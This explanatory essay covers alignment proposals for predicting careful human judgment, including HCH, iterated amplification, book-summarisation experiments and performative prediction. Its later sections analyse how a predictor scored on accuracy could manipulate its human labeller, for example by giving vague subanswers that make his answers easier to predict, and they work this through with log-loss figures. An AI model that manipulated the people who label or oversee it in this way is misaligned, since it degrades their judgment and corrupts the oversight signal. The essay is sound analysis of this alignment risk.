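# Training AI to predict human deliberation without steering the human

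## What would a predictor of human deliberation predict?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In one family of alignment proposals, developers train a model, called a *predictor*, to output the answer a person would give to a question after thinking it over carefully. They then use its outputs as advice, as decisions, or as a standard for judging other systems. In many versions, the person may also ask the predictor subquestions while thinking, since someone with a capable assistant can answer harder questions than someone alone. The predictor then helps produce the answer it has to predict.

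Training uses a *prediction loss*, a number that grows with the gap between the model's output and the person's actual answer. If a person puts the probability of a statement at 0.9 and the model outputs 0.7, the squared-error loss is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over many such cases.

### Why the considered answer

First reactions are much easier to collect than considered answers, and many commercial systems rely on them. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student who wants recommendations for video lectures. Clicks and likes mostly record snap judgments. These will identify a lecture that is inaudible or off topic, but a lecture that looks useful at first glance can turn out to be full of errors once someone has tracked down its sources.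 The student would rather have recommendations based on the careful check. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a slide talk by Evans on the same project, warns that a system that maximises an easy-to-collect signal may also score well on slow judgment for a while, because the two correlate, but will eventually diverge from it.

Another, more ambitious reason to predict deliberation is that some alignment researchers want AI systems to decide each step as a human would, instead of pursuing their own goals. Evans and colleagues think this is promising only if the systems imitate deliberate decisions. A system that made thousands of such judgments per second might be far more capable than any person and still reason in a way people could follow.

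The obstacle is the expense of collecting examples. If finding the errors in one lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, nobody will pay for a million examples. The target also needs a definition, because no living person has thought about the hardest questions for long enough, and it is unclear what one would collect for them even with unlimited money.

### Considered judgment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an answer in *Implementing our considered judgment*. Suppose a person has a few days to work on a question using all the usual means, such as reasoning, programming, experiments and conversation. The person also has an oracle that immediately answers any other question with that person's own considered judgment about it, meaning whatever the person would have written if the whole process had started from that question.

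The definition is circular, and a little notation shows why this does no harm. Let J be any function that takes a question and returns an answer. Let R[J] be the function that returns, for each question, what the person writes after a few days of work with free use of J. R[J] ought to be at least as good as J, since the person can always consult J and copy out the reply. J reflects the person's considered judgment when

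J = R[J],

that is, when further reflection with J's help leaves every answer where it was. A function with this property is a *fixed point* of R. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists, provided J may give randomised answers.

Christiano's clearest example is chess. To decide whether White wins from some position, the person lists White's moves and asks J, for each, whether White wins from the resulting position. If the answer is yes for any of them, White wins. The person handles each of those positions in the same way, down to checkmates that anyone can recognise (drawn games and repetitions need some care). By induction, even a mediocre player's considered judgment about chess can be perfect. Most questions cannot be broken down this cleanly, and Christiano does not claim they can. He also grants that the definition would not be much use for a four-year-old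 asked about political economy. He hopes that adults with a few days to spare are past some threshold, because they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?"

However, a fixed point need not be a good one. Christiano imagines an answer V that works like a virus. Anyone who reads V writes down V as their own answer, whatever the question. If J always returns V, then so does R[J], and the equation holds. He thinks such an extreme case is unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions unaided, but he takes milder versions seriously where questions depend on one another in circles.

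The essay also shows how a predictor could replace the oracle. Let J(Q) be the predictor's guess at the entry that will follow question Q in a log of questions and answers. In the procedure described in *Implementing our considered judgment*, a copy of the essay on the wiki Arbital, the machine just returns this guess 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it also draws a training question, the person answers it while consulting J, and the question and answer are added to the log. A perfect predictor would then satisfy J = R[J], since every answer in the log came from a person who was using J.

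Christiano found a flaw in his first draft of this proposal. If the training questions are random files, nearly all of them are gibberish, so a predictor could be right 99.999% of the time and still get every meaningful question wrong. His fix is to have the predictor also generate the training questions, by guessing which questions people will actually ask J.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) gives a later, shorter formulation that has become standard. It describes Hugh, who has access to a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This arrangement is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In the notation above, the machine is a J that equals R[J].

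As an example of the recursion, suppose someone asks Hugh how long tonight's flight will take. He knows the scheduled time, and he asks the machine about the weather, the crew's competence and congestion at the destination. This breakdown follows an example in the earlier essay.

- One level down, a copy of Hugh has only the question about the crew. He asks the machine about the captain and, separately, about the first officer.
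- Two levels down, a copy of Hugh has only the question about the captain. He looks at the captain's record, sees twenty years on the route, and answers without asking anything further. Another copy does the same for the first officer.

The copies, each of whom saw only part of the problem, then pass their answers back up. The copy in the middle reads both reports and writes that the crew is unlikely to cause delay. Hugh reads this *subanswer* along with those on weather and congestion, adds twenty minutes for a headwind, and gives his estimate.

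Readers of the post asked how the recursion stops. It never stops if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, because each copy does the same and nobody does any work. One commenter, Vaniver, replied that it will stop if each copy answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions, perhaps with a note of how far the splitting has gone so that loops can be detected. Christiano agreed that when questions do loop, the definition fails to determine a unique HCH, and he would not count on a training method to find a good solution by luck.

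People can only guess how much such a tree could achieve. Christiano was asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each copy thinks for one day and makes ten queries. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of thought. He guessed that it might start with no calculus and get to general relativity, but added that most people are less optimistic. His questioner doubted it, arguing that one day is too short for any single copy to become fluent in calculus.

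### The versions someone could build

HCH calls for perfect imitation at every level, so nobody can build it. Christiano therefore defines versions around components that could exist:

- **HCH^P** starts from a prediction algorithm P. It is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P.
- **Max-HCH** starts from a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to obtain a high score. It is the algorithm's output when it maximises the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCH.
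- **Market HCH** starts from a prediction market, where traders bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts. It is the market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting that same market.

None of these can be more capable than the component inside it. Christiano's intuition is that max-HCH could probably match its component's capability and that the other two probably could not. He is unsure whether any of them would keep to the human's judgment. If Hugh distrusts much of what he reads, he gets less out of the machine but is more likely to end up with answers that serve his interests.

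Christiano notes that HCH^P is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. In the flight example, P's prediction of HCH is a prediction of the estimate Hugh would give if every subanswer came from a perfect copy of Hugh. P isn't part of that definition, so its outputs can't change the target, but nobody can observe the target either. HCH^P is the estimate the real Hugh gives when he can put his subquestions to P. A researcher can record that estimate and use it as a training label, but it depends on P's answers. P wrote the report about the crew, and if that report had described the crew as inexperienced, Hugh would have given a different estimate, which would have changed P's target.

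Christiano expects HCH^P to make worse predictions in general, but notes that it is easier to implement. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier wording of the post, makes the same distinction for max-HCH. Maximising the score that the ideal HCH would assign seems much more likely to yield good actions, but conventional training won't work because nobody can supply those scores as feedback.

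Predicting single answers well is not enough for P to close the gap between the two. Jessica Taylor gives a small example in *Predicting HCH using expert advice*. Suppose a person will answer 0 to question *a* and 1 to question *b*, or the other way round, and the predictor cannot tell which. Its best forecast for each question is an even chance of 0 or 1. The person's two answers are certain to sum to 1, but if each answer is sampled from its own forecast, the sum is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. Forecasting the answers separately loses the link between them, and a large tree of calls contains many such links.

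Taylor gave up on recovering them from untrusted predictors, because a bad predictor could distort the links in ways that short tests would miss. She still thinks the tree of separate forecasts is useful as a collaboration among slightly different versions of one person, and reports that Christiano agrees.

### An early attempt with real people

In 2018, Evans and colleagues at Oxford and the research organisation Ought published a first test of whether machine learning could predict slow human judgments. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 volunteers on two tasks. In the first, Fermi estimation, participants used general knowledge and rough calculation to answer questions such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the second, they judged whether statements by American politicians were true. They could use a search engine for this task, and the verdicts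 of the fact-checking site Politifact served as the standard. Participants gave each answer as a probability. On a Fermi question they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, then 60 more to revise it, then another 180 for the slow answer. For the political statements, these periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

The models had to predict the slow answers, and the researchers scored the predictions by mean squared error. They also hid most of the slow answers during training, leaving about 3% in the harshest condition, to imitate settings where slow answers are hard to collect.

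| Method | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, about 3% | Politifact, all slow answers | Politifact, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
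| Predict the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

Collaborative filtering, the technique behind film recommendations, infers one person's rating from those of similar people. The best method here was cruder and pooled all answers to the same question, ignoring both the question's wording and who was answering. With every slow answer available, its error was 29% lower than that of a constant 50% guess on Fermi questions and 10% lower on political statements. It could not help predict answers to a question that no human had yet answered.

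In the bottom row, a model that knew the truth and predicted it with full confidence did far worse than one that always guessed 50%, because people hedge and are sometimes wrong. A model lowers its prediction loss by matching the person's judgments, including their doubts and mistakes.

The researchers acknowledged that the dataset had failed as a testing ground. Slow answers were only modestly better than fast ones, differences between participants were hard to tell from noise, and the models had too little to learn from, with fewer than 2,500 questions per task. An earlier pilot with other participants and longer time limits had found a wider gap between fast and slow answers. Evans reports that accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest answers to 79% for the slowest on Fermi questions, and from 56% to 65% on political ones. The methods predate capable language models, and "slow" meant minutes,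 whereas Christiano's definition allows days.

### The human reads the predictor's answers

In HCH^P, Hugh sees a model's prediction before he answers, which the volunteers of 2018 never did. The set-up gives the model *influence*, because Hugh reads its report on the crew and his estimate depends on it. Any useful assistant has influence of this kind. There is *reward for influence* if the training procedure favours a report because of what the report did to Hugh's estimate. The model is *choosing for the sake of influence* if its computation selects a report because of how Hugh will react, and only this is *steering*. A system can have influence without any reward for it, and a training procedure can reward influence in a model that has not learned to predict anyone's reactions.

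Hugh, whose answer serves as the label, reads the predictor's answers before giving his own. The predictor can lower its loss by predicting his conclusion more accurately. If training rewards influence, it can also lower its loss by giving him subanswers that make his conclusion easier to predict. For example, it could report for every flight that weather, crew and congestion will make no difference. Hugh would then repeat the scheduled time, and the predictor would match him almost exactly, but his estimate would be worse than if he had read honest reports.

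## How does iterated amplification train the predictor?

The definition of HCH^P does not specify how an untrained model could learn to give useful subanswers. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a training procedure called *iterated amplification* and tried it on small problems. They designed it for tasks that nobody can label well, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's quick judgment of the designs may be far from the best one, and waiting to see how a finished system performs would take about ten years per example.

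Iterated amplification addresses this by letting the person use the model while producing the label. Let H be the human and X the model in training. In *Amplify^H(X)*, H answers a question with the help of several calls to the current X. H asks a subquestion, reads X's subanswer, perhaps asks another, and then writes an answer. Training moves X's answers towards those H gives with this help. In the transit case, H might ask X what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly, then weigh the replies.

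The weighing involves value judgments, such as how much risk a city should accept, and there is no outside measure of whether H got them right. Christiano and colleagues compare their method with AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by imitating the results of its own search. AlphaZero had an external objective, since the rules of the game determine who wins. In iterated amplification, the objective exists only in how H combines the subanswers, so X has to learn it from that.

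### Four processes at once

A person could not answer the millions of questions that training needs, even with X's help. The researchers therefore add a second model, H', which learns to play H's part. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. For a question Q, H asks a subquestion Q1 and X returns a subanswer A1. After k subquestions, where k is a fixed number, H writes the final answer A. The system stores the transcript (Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A).
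2. H' trains on these transcripts. It learns to predict each of H's decisions, meaning the subquestions and the final answer, from what came before. It does not have to produce the subanswers, which are X's job.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. From each of these runs, the system keeps only the pair (Q, A).
4. X trains on the pairs by ordinary supervised learning. It receives Q and learns to output A.

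X predicts the answer to a whole question, while H' predicts one move at a time. H' should need much less data, because asking a sensible subquestion and combining the replies is easier than solving the whole problem. H's own final answers reach X only through H'.

The fourth process doesn't use the subquestions, so X has to answer each question directly. Christiano and colleagues regard the breakdown into subquestions as an artefact of training and expect X to find its own, often quite different, way to the answer. If all goes well, the finished X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. With two subquestions per question, ten levels of breakdown give a tree with 1,024 copies of H at the bottom, and X approximates the whole tree's answer in one step.

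### One question, two rounds

One of the 2018 tasks is simple enough to trace by hand. X receives a shuffle that sends each numbered item to a new place, and must predict where an item ends up after several applications. Suppose the shuffle sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, and 2 to 7. If X is asked where item 1 ends up after four applications, the correct answer is 7.

H's rule for applying the shuffle four times is to apply it twice, then twice more to the result. H can apply it twice without X by looking up single steps. These look-ups are called *primitive questions* in the experiments, and H always receives the correct answers to them.

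In the first round, X still answers at random. To find where four applications of a shuffle take item 1, H asks X where two applications take item 1 and gets 6, then asks where two applications take item 6 and gets 4. H writes 4, and the question and wrong answer go into X's training data. The same data includes the question of where two applications take item 1. H looks up that the shuffle takes 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, and correctly writes 5. Over many shuffles, X learns to carry out two applications from pairs like the second, but it can learn little from pairs like the first.

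In the second round, the original question comes up again. X now outputs 5 for the first subquestion. H then asks where two applications take item 5, X outputs 7, and H writes 7. X can then learn to carry out four applications, which will let H answer questions about eight.

H followed the same rule both times, but the label for the same question changed from 4 to 7 because X's subanswers had changed. Christiano and colleagues describe this as X chasing a moving target. In their experiments, X was always less accurate than the combination it was copying, Amplify^H'(X). The combination was slightly less accurate on questions one level deeper than X was on the shallower ones, because it needed several correct subanswers for each deeper question.

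In the actual procedure, all four processes run continuously instead of in separate rounds. To keep the training target stable, the researchers take the third process's subanswers from an average of X's recent versions, over about 1,000 batches of training data, instead of from the latest version. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a version with distinct generations, in which a finished model X_k answers the subquestions and the user's answers become labels for X_(k+1), which then helps label data for X_(k+2). In both versions, the model's outputs influence later labels, but whether training rewards this influence depends on how the gradient is computed.

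### Why the model of the human has to keep learning

H' has to keep learning throughout training because it predicts how H will respond to X's subanswers, and those keep changing. In the flight example, X at first sends Hugh gibberish about the crew and the weather, so he ignores it and writes down the scheduled time. An H' that had seen only these transcripts could learn to write down the scheduled time whatever the reports contain. Later, X's reports improve and Hugh starts to adjust his estimate for a storm or a slow crew. If H' had stopped learning before then, it would still write down the scheduled time, and X would learn from labels that no longer match what Hugh would say.

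For this reason, the first process never stops, so H keeps answering a few questions with the current X and H' keeps training on the new transcripts. This form of iterated amplification includes, by design, a model of how a person reacts to X's words.

### The five experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five algorithmic tasks. They used a hand-coded program in place of the human, H, to break each task down.

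| Task | Question | How the program breaks it down | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 applications of a shuffle? | Apply the shuffle half as many times, twice over, with one extra step for odd numbers | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the two earlier values, combine them | 6,000 |
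| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this one? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask the same question from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point of a network to another? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

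Training began with instances of size 8 and went up to size 64. The difficulty rose whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its current data. For comparison, the researchers trained another model directly on correct answers, using a similar schedule.

X learned all five tasks, with "at worst a modest slowdown" compared with the model that had the correct answers. Direct supervision took tens of millions of labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues say amplification took tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, and the table lists 6,000 to 24,000 per task. If an expert had to supply the examples, collecting tens of thousands would be a large project, but collecting tens of millions would be impossible.

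Iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question as the comparison method. Producing one training pair takes between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H'. X then trains on the pair about ten times before the system discards it, so making a label takes about as much computation as learning from it. The researchers produced the labels in parallel on a second machine, so the two methods took the same wall-clock time.

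This is good evidence that a model can start from random answers and learn from labels it helped to produce without its errors compounding until training collapses, which wasn't obvious in advance. However, the conditions were favourable. The primitive questions gave every chain of reasoning a correct starting point, and the researchers chose the training questions so that every subquestion the program might generate was reasonably likely to appear among them. Christiano's earlier proposal had run into trouble here because random training questions turned out to be nearly all gibberish. In a realistic setting, the designer would have to construct a suitable range of questions.

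### What a program in the human's place cannot show

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate such messy breakdowns. They argue that both are plausible. The copies of X don't have to collaborate efficiently, because a team that does 10% better than a single copy provides a useful training signal. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics. Human organisations outperform individuals even without these advantages. This argument by analogy is reasonable, but the 2018 experiments provide no evidence for it.

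The experiments provide even less evidence about steering, because X cannot persuade the program standing in for H. In the shuffle task, X can change H's answer only by naming a different item. Hugh, however, could read two reports with the same facts about the same crew and reach different estimates because one sounded more confident. A predictor can exploit such reactions only in a human who has them, and nobody in these experiments read anything X wrote.

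The researchers could compute the correct answers for all five tasks, so they could check that X was getting better at the task and not just at matching its labels. There is no such check for the transit system, where a lower error could mean either that X has learned to judge transit systems as H does or that H has become easier to predict.

### Imitative amplification

The version with a real person is usually called *imitative amplification*. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

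Amp(M) is the same idea as Amplify^H(X), but its definition doesn't fix the number of subquestions or require a separate H'. "Imitative" means that the model learns from the assisted human's answers. Christiano and colleagues also mention training the model to maximise a reward supplied by the assisted human, which they suspect many important applications would need.

Hubinger writes that with unlimited data, model capacity and training time, M would reach the fixed point of this process, which is HCH. This assumes that there is only one fixed point, and Christiano had already conceded that there may be several when subquestions loop. Hubinger argues for aiming at HCH because the tree in the limit consists entirely of humans. If all the problem-solving comes from people whose instructions the developers control, the result is more likely to be safe. It is less clear how capable the result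 would be, because imitative amplification won't solve hard problems if they need flashes of insight that no tree of separate people can reproduce.

Hubinger also notes that a human need not answer every time. M can replace H in a fixed share of cases, or mainly in those where it is confident, and he considers the result effectively the same. H' had this role in the 2018 procedure. Both substitutions greatly reduce the human work, but models then produce some of the labels, and the result can be the same only if the model replacing the human responds to subanswers as the human would.

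### Summarising whole books

In 2021, an OpenAI team that included Christiano used a loop of this kind with real people. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. A labeller needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write the summary. Together, these took over 50 times as long as a single task in the team's procedure.

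The procedure cuts a book into about 200 passages. The model summarises each passage, and software joins 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text for the model to summarise. This continues, usually for three levels above the passages, until one summary covers the whole book. For training, the team picked tasks from this tree. For tasks above the lowest level, the labeller saw summaries written by an existing model, and either wrote a summary of them or chose the better of two candidates. The model first learned to reproduce the summaries that people had written, then learned by reinforcement to produce summaries that people would prefer.

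The first stage is very close to imitative amplification. A person reads the model's subanswers and writes an answer, and the model learns to output what the person wrote. Wu and colleagues call their approach a specific instantiation of iterated amplification, with some differences. A fixed algorithm divides the book, so people never choose a subquestion. Training starts from the lowest level, and the team never trained a single model to go from book to summary in one step. The second stage is less similar to imitative amplification, because the model learns to produce what people rate highly, which may not be what they would have written.

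The team tested the trained models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which were in the training data. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and both rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

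An error in the model's summary of *Pride and Prejudice* shows how much the labellers depended on the model. In one passage, a character asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. Given only that passage, the model wrote that he was proposing marriage. The team told labellers to judge each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree. Under those instructions, a labeller one level up would read that he had proposed and have no reason to correct it.

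### Did the summarising model shift its own inputs?

Wu and colleagues report that their models changed their own input data, an effect they call *auto-induced distributional shift*. Each new model trained on summaries that an earlier model had written. When the new model then ran on a whole book, it had to summarise its own lower-level summaries, which differed from anything in its training data. The team expected the effect to be worse higher up the tree and later in the book, but did not systematically measure its severity. To limit the effect, they concentrated early training on the lower levels, and found that more training there generally led to better-rated summaries one level up.

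The model influenced its own later inputs, as happens in any loop where outputs are fed back in, and the mismatch made its task harder. But nothing in the team's account suggests that the model was steering, in the sense of writing summaries to bring about a particular change. The training set-up gave it little incentive to steer. The team scored each summary as a separate task and passed no reward from one part of the tree to another, so a chapter summary earned nothing for making the summary of the whole book easier to write.

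They did observe that labellers agreed with each other less when the model-written summaries they used as subanswers were less coherent. People's answers are easier to predict when they agree, so clearer subanswers probably made these labellers more predictable. That is a harmless way for a model to make people predictable, so a rise in predictability would not by itself be evidence of steering.

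The team also found that training on the full tree did no better than training on one small part of it, and their last large full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. They listed poor inputs and noisier labels at the upper levels among the possible causes, but could not rule out a simple bug.

### Recursion without a person

Recent language models can break down a task and call copies of themselves on the parts. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that inspects the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece. On a task that requires comparing all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, 43.9 with the programming environment but no calls to a second model, 58 with one level of calls, and 76 with three. Recursion therefore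 accounts for only part of the gain. On questions about large code repositories, a third level brought the score back down to where it had been with no calls.

They also trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to work this way. It learned from 1,000 records of a much larger model doing so, and its results improved by a median of 28% across four tasks. The small model learned when to make a call and what to do with the reply, which resembles the job of H' in the 2018 procedure. But it learned this by imitating another model. No person asks the subquestions or reads the subanswers, so it has no human reactions to learn to predict.

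Iterated amplification gives each copy only its own subquestion, and there is also some evidence that this may help. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same worked solutions in different forms. One model read all the steps in a single growing text. The other opened a fresh context for each subproblem and passed back only the answer, a scheme from *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026). With enough data, the first model caught up with the second on problems like those in training, but its accuracy collapsed on modestly longer ones, where the second model stayed accurate.

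A model that can see everything may learn a shortcut. For example, if an intermediate result equals the final answer in the training examples, the model can learn to copy that number instead of doing the calculation. Isolation hides such cues. This supports the recursive half of iterated amplification, but the labels come from computations with known answers and provide no evidence about human judgment.

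*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes training a model on artificial chains of tasks. The model solves one task, submits the answer to an automatic check, and hands the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself. In *LADDER* (2025), the model writes easier variants of a hard problem and learns from those first, with a numerical check as the reward. This method scored 73% on problems from the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals, and 90% with further training at test time. Both methods depend on automatic checks, but Christiano proposed amplification for questions where no such check is available.

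### People without a predictor

Other recent work does involve people who supervise or judge a model's work with its help. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is about a non-expert who wants a stronger model to write the requirements for a piece of software. ("Steering" here refers to the user directing the model.) The user plays something like H's part, since their judgments guide a model with more expertise. But the paper measures how well the requirements reflect what the user had in mind, not how well a model predicts the user's judgments.

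The studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) come closer to what the 2018 experiments left out, because real people consulted a model and then gave their own answers. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had found that a person with a model did better than either alone on two standard sets of questions. The new studies tried more structured help, in subjects where the participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and found no overall advantage over simply talking to the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which reviews similar attempts to help human raters with AI, calls the results "promising but mixed". In one of its examples, an AI critic did better than individual humans, but humans working with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

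These findings bear on the main assumption of iterated amplification, that Amplify^H(X) does better than X. If a person adds nothing to what a strong model already knows, the assisted answers are no better than the model's own, and training on them won't improve the model. The studies concern questions with known answers, where a strong model has the advantage. A person has more to contribute to a question like which transit system to choose, where the answer depends on what people value, but it is also much harder to tell in such cases whether the model has informed the person's judgment or changed it for the worse.

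## Why would a predictor scored on accuracy steer the human?

A model that forecasts the weather can lower its loss only by forecasting better, because the weather doesn't react to forecasts. People, however, react to predictions about them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about, and founded the study of such predictions in machine learning.

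Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the result. The survey gives two examples that work in opposite directions. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

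A prediction that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, is too broad in claiming that performative effects occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. But Hugh reads what his predictor writes, so its predictions can affect him.

### Three routes from an answer to a label

A predictor's answer can change the label on which training scores it in three ways:

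- **Subanswers in the same episode.** Hugh asks about the crew, reads the predictor's report, and writes his flight estimate a few minutes later. His estimate is the label for the main question.
- **Answers released earlier.** Suppose the predictor has told Hugh for months that crews make no difference. He stops asking about crews, and his later estimates take less into account. Answers can also spread to people who never used the predictor, and some of those people may supply labels later.
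- **A forecast of the human's own answer.** Before Hugh commits himself, a screen tells him that he will probably say four hours and twenty minutes. He may adopt the figure to save effort, or he may resist it.

Plain iterated amplification is designed so that the human, H, reads the model X's answers to subquestions within the same episode. X's outputs also shape the labels from which later versions of X learn. H normally doesn't see a forecast of the final answer, because X's answer to the main question goes only to the training procedure. But if H passes the main question to X unchanged, X's reply is in effect a forecast of what H is about to write. Christiano's definition of considered judgment allows this.

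### A vague report that pays

Suppose Hugh wants to know whether an hour is long enough to change planes. He asks the predictor about his incoming flight, reads its report, and answers yes or no. The predictor also states a probability for each of his possible answers. Its loss is the *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer Hugh chose, measured in nats. Language models train on the same kind of loss.

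A full report mentions a slow crew, a clear sky and a long walk between the gates. These considerations nearly balance, so Hugh could go either way. The best forecast is 50% for each answer, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats whatever he says.

A vague report just states that conditions are normal. Hugh then falls back on a stock reply, that an hour is plenty, 95% of the time. The best forecast is now 95% for yes, and the expected loss is

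0.95 × 0.0513 + 0.05 × 2.9957 = 0.199 nats.

The vague report therefore saves the predictor about 0.495 nats on the main question (0.6931 − 0.1985, rounded).

However, the report is itself the answer to a question, and its own training target is what Hugh would have written about the incoming flight with the predictor's help. A vague report will usually fit that target less well. Let *c* be the extra loss.

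| | Full report | Vague report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Hugh answers yes | 50% | 95% |
| Best expected loss on the main question | 0.693 | 0.199 |
| Extra loss on the report's own target | 0 | *c* |
| Total | 0.693 | 0.199 + *c* |

If training gives both losses equal weight, the vague report scores better whenever *c* is below 0.495. If the main question counts double, the threshold rises to 0.989.

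The size of *c* depends on how close the vague report is to something Hugh might have written. Suppose the system shows him the report the model considers most probable, and the full and vague reports are nearly tied. A small change in the model's probabilities then switches which one he sees, and *c* is close to zero. If Hugh would never have written the vague report, *c* can be very large, because log loss has no upper limit. Steering therefore adds the least log loss where several subanswers are about equally defensible and differ mainly in their effect on the reader.

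The vague report would lower the model's loss by 0.495 nats regardless of why it is vague, even if the model had no information about the crew. The report would count as steering only if the model's computation selected it because of how Hugh would react.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how a model can lower its loss in two ways by writing the loss after deployment as a sum:

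loss after deployment = loss on current data + (loss on the data the model brings about − loss on current data).

Reducing the loss on current data is ordinary learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it steering when the bracket is negative, meaning that a change in the data lowers the loss, regardless of how the model chose its outputs.

In Hugh's case, the current data come from an honest model whose full reports leave him undecided. A new model writes vague reports and forecasts yes at 95%. On the current data, its loss would be 1.524 nats, more than twice the honest model's 0.693. Once Hugh reads the vague reports, its loss falls to 0.199, so the bracket is −1.325. A developer would therefore reject the new model after testing it on old transcripts, but prefer it after measuring its loss in use.

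*Performative Power* (2022) applies the same calculation to firms. A firm that fits its model to historical data treats its customers' behaviour as fixed. A firm that minimises its loss after deployment can do at least as well, because it can also steer people "towards more predictable behavior". This result concerns the lowest achievable loss, not whether gradient training would reach it.

### Why predictable answers score better

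A different loss would not remove the vague report's advantage. A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known, with higher numbers for better forecasts. It is *proper* if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the highest expected score by reporting their true probabilities, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. The log score (log loss with its sign reversed) and the quadratic score (based on squared error) are both strictly proper, and people use them because they reward honest forecasts.

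But properness only ranks different forecasts of the same situation. A full report and a vague one create different situations, and the predictor can forecast honestly in both. The choice between them then depends on *G*(*q*), the expected score of an honest forecast when yes has probability *q*.

For every proper scoring rule, *G* is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. A fixed forecast's expected score is *q* times its score if Hugh says yes, plus (1 − *q*) times its score if he says no, so its graph against *q* is a straight line. Every possible forecast has such a line, and because the rule is proper, the honest forecast's line is the highest at each *q*. *G* is therefore the upper edge of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.

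*G* is a convex function of *q*, so it is highest where Hugh's answer is certain. Under the log score, *G* is −0.693 when *q* is 0.5, −0.199 when *q* is 0.95, and 0 when his answer is certain. With the quadratic score written as 1 minus the squared error, the corresponding values are 0.75, 0.9525 and 1. Other rules can put the minimum at a different *q*, but no strictly proper rule makes *G* flat.

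If the rule treats yes and no alike, a more certain outcome always scores higher. A rule that treats them differently can reward the forecaster for making the outcome less certain. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a 2022 post that later became a paper, gives the example *G*(*q*) = *q*². This function increases throughout the range from 0 to 1, so the forecaster gains from making yes more likely even when that makes the outcome less predictable, as a move from 10% to 50% does.

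*G* also rises when people become predictable for good reasons, as the book labellers probably did when they had clearer summaries. The incentive is harmful on questions where careful thought leaves a person undecided, because helping the person think carefully then makes the predictor less accurate.

### When people can see the forecast

A predictor can send Hugh a vague report and still forecast his final answer honestly, because it influences him through the report, which is separate from the forecast. If Hugh sees the forecast, the same number both predicts his answer and influences it.

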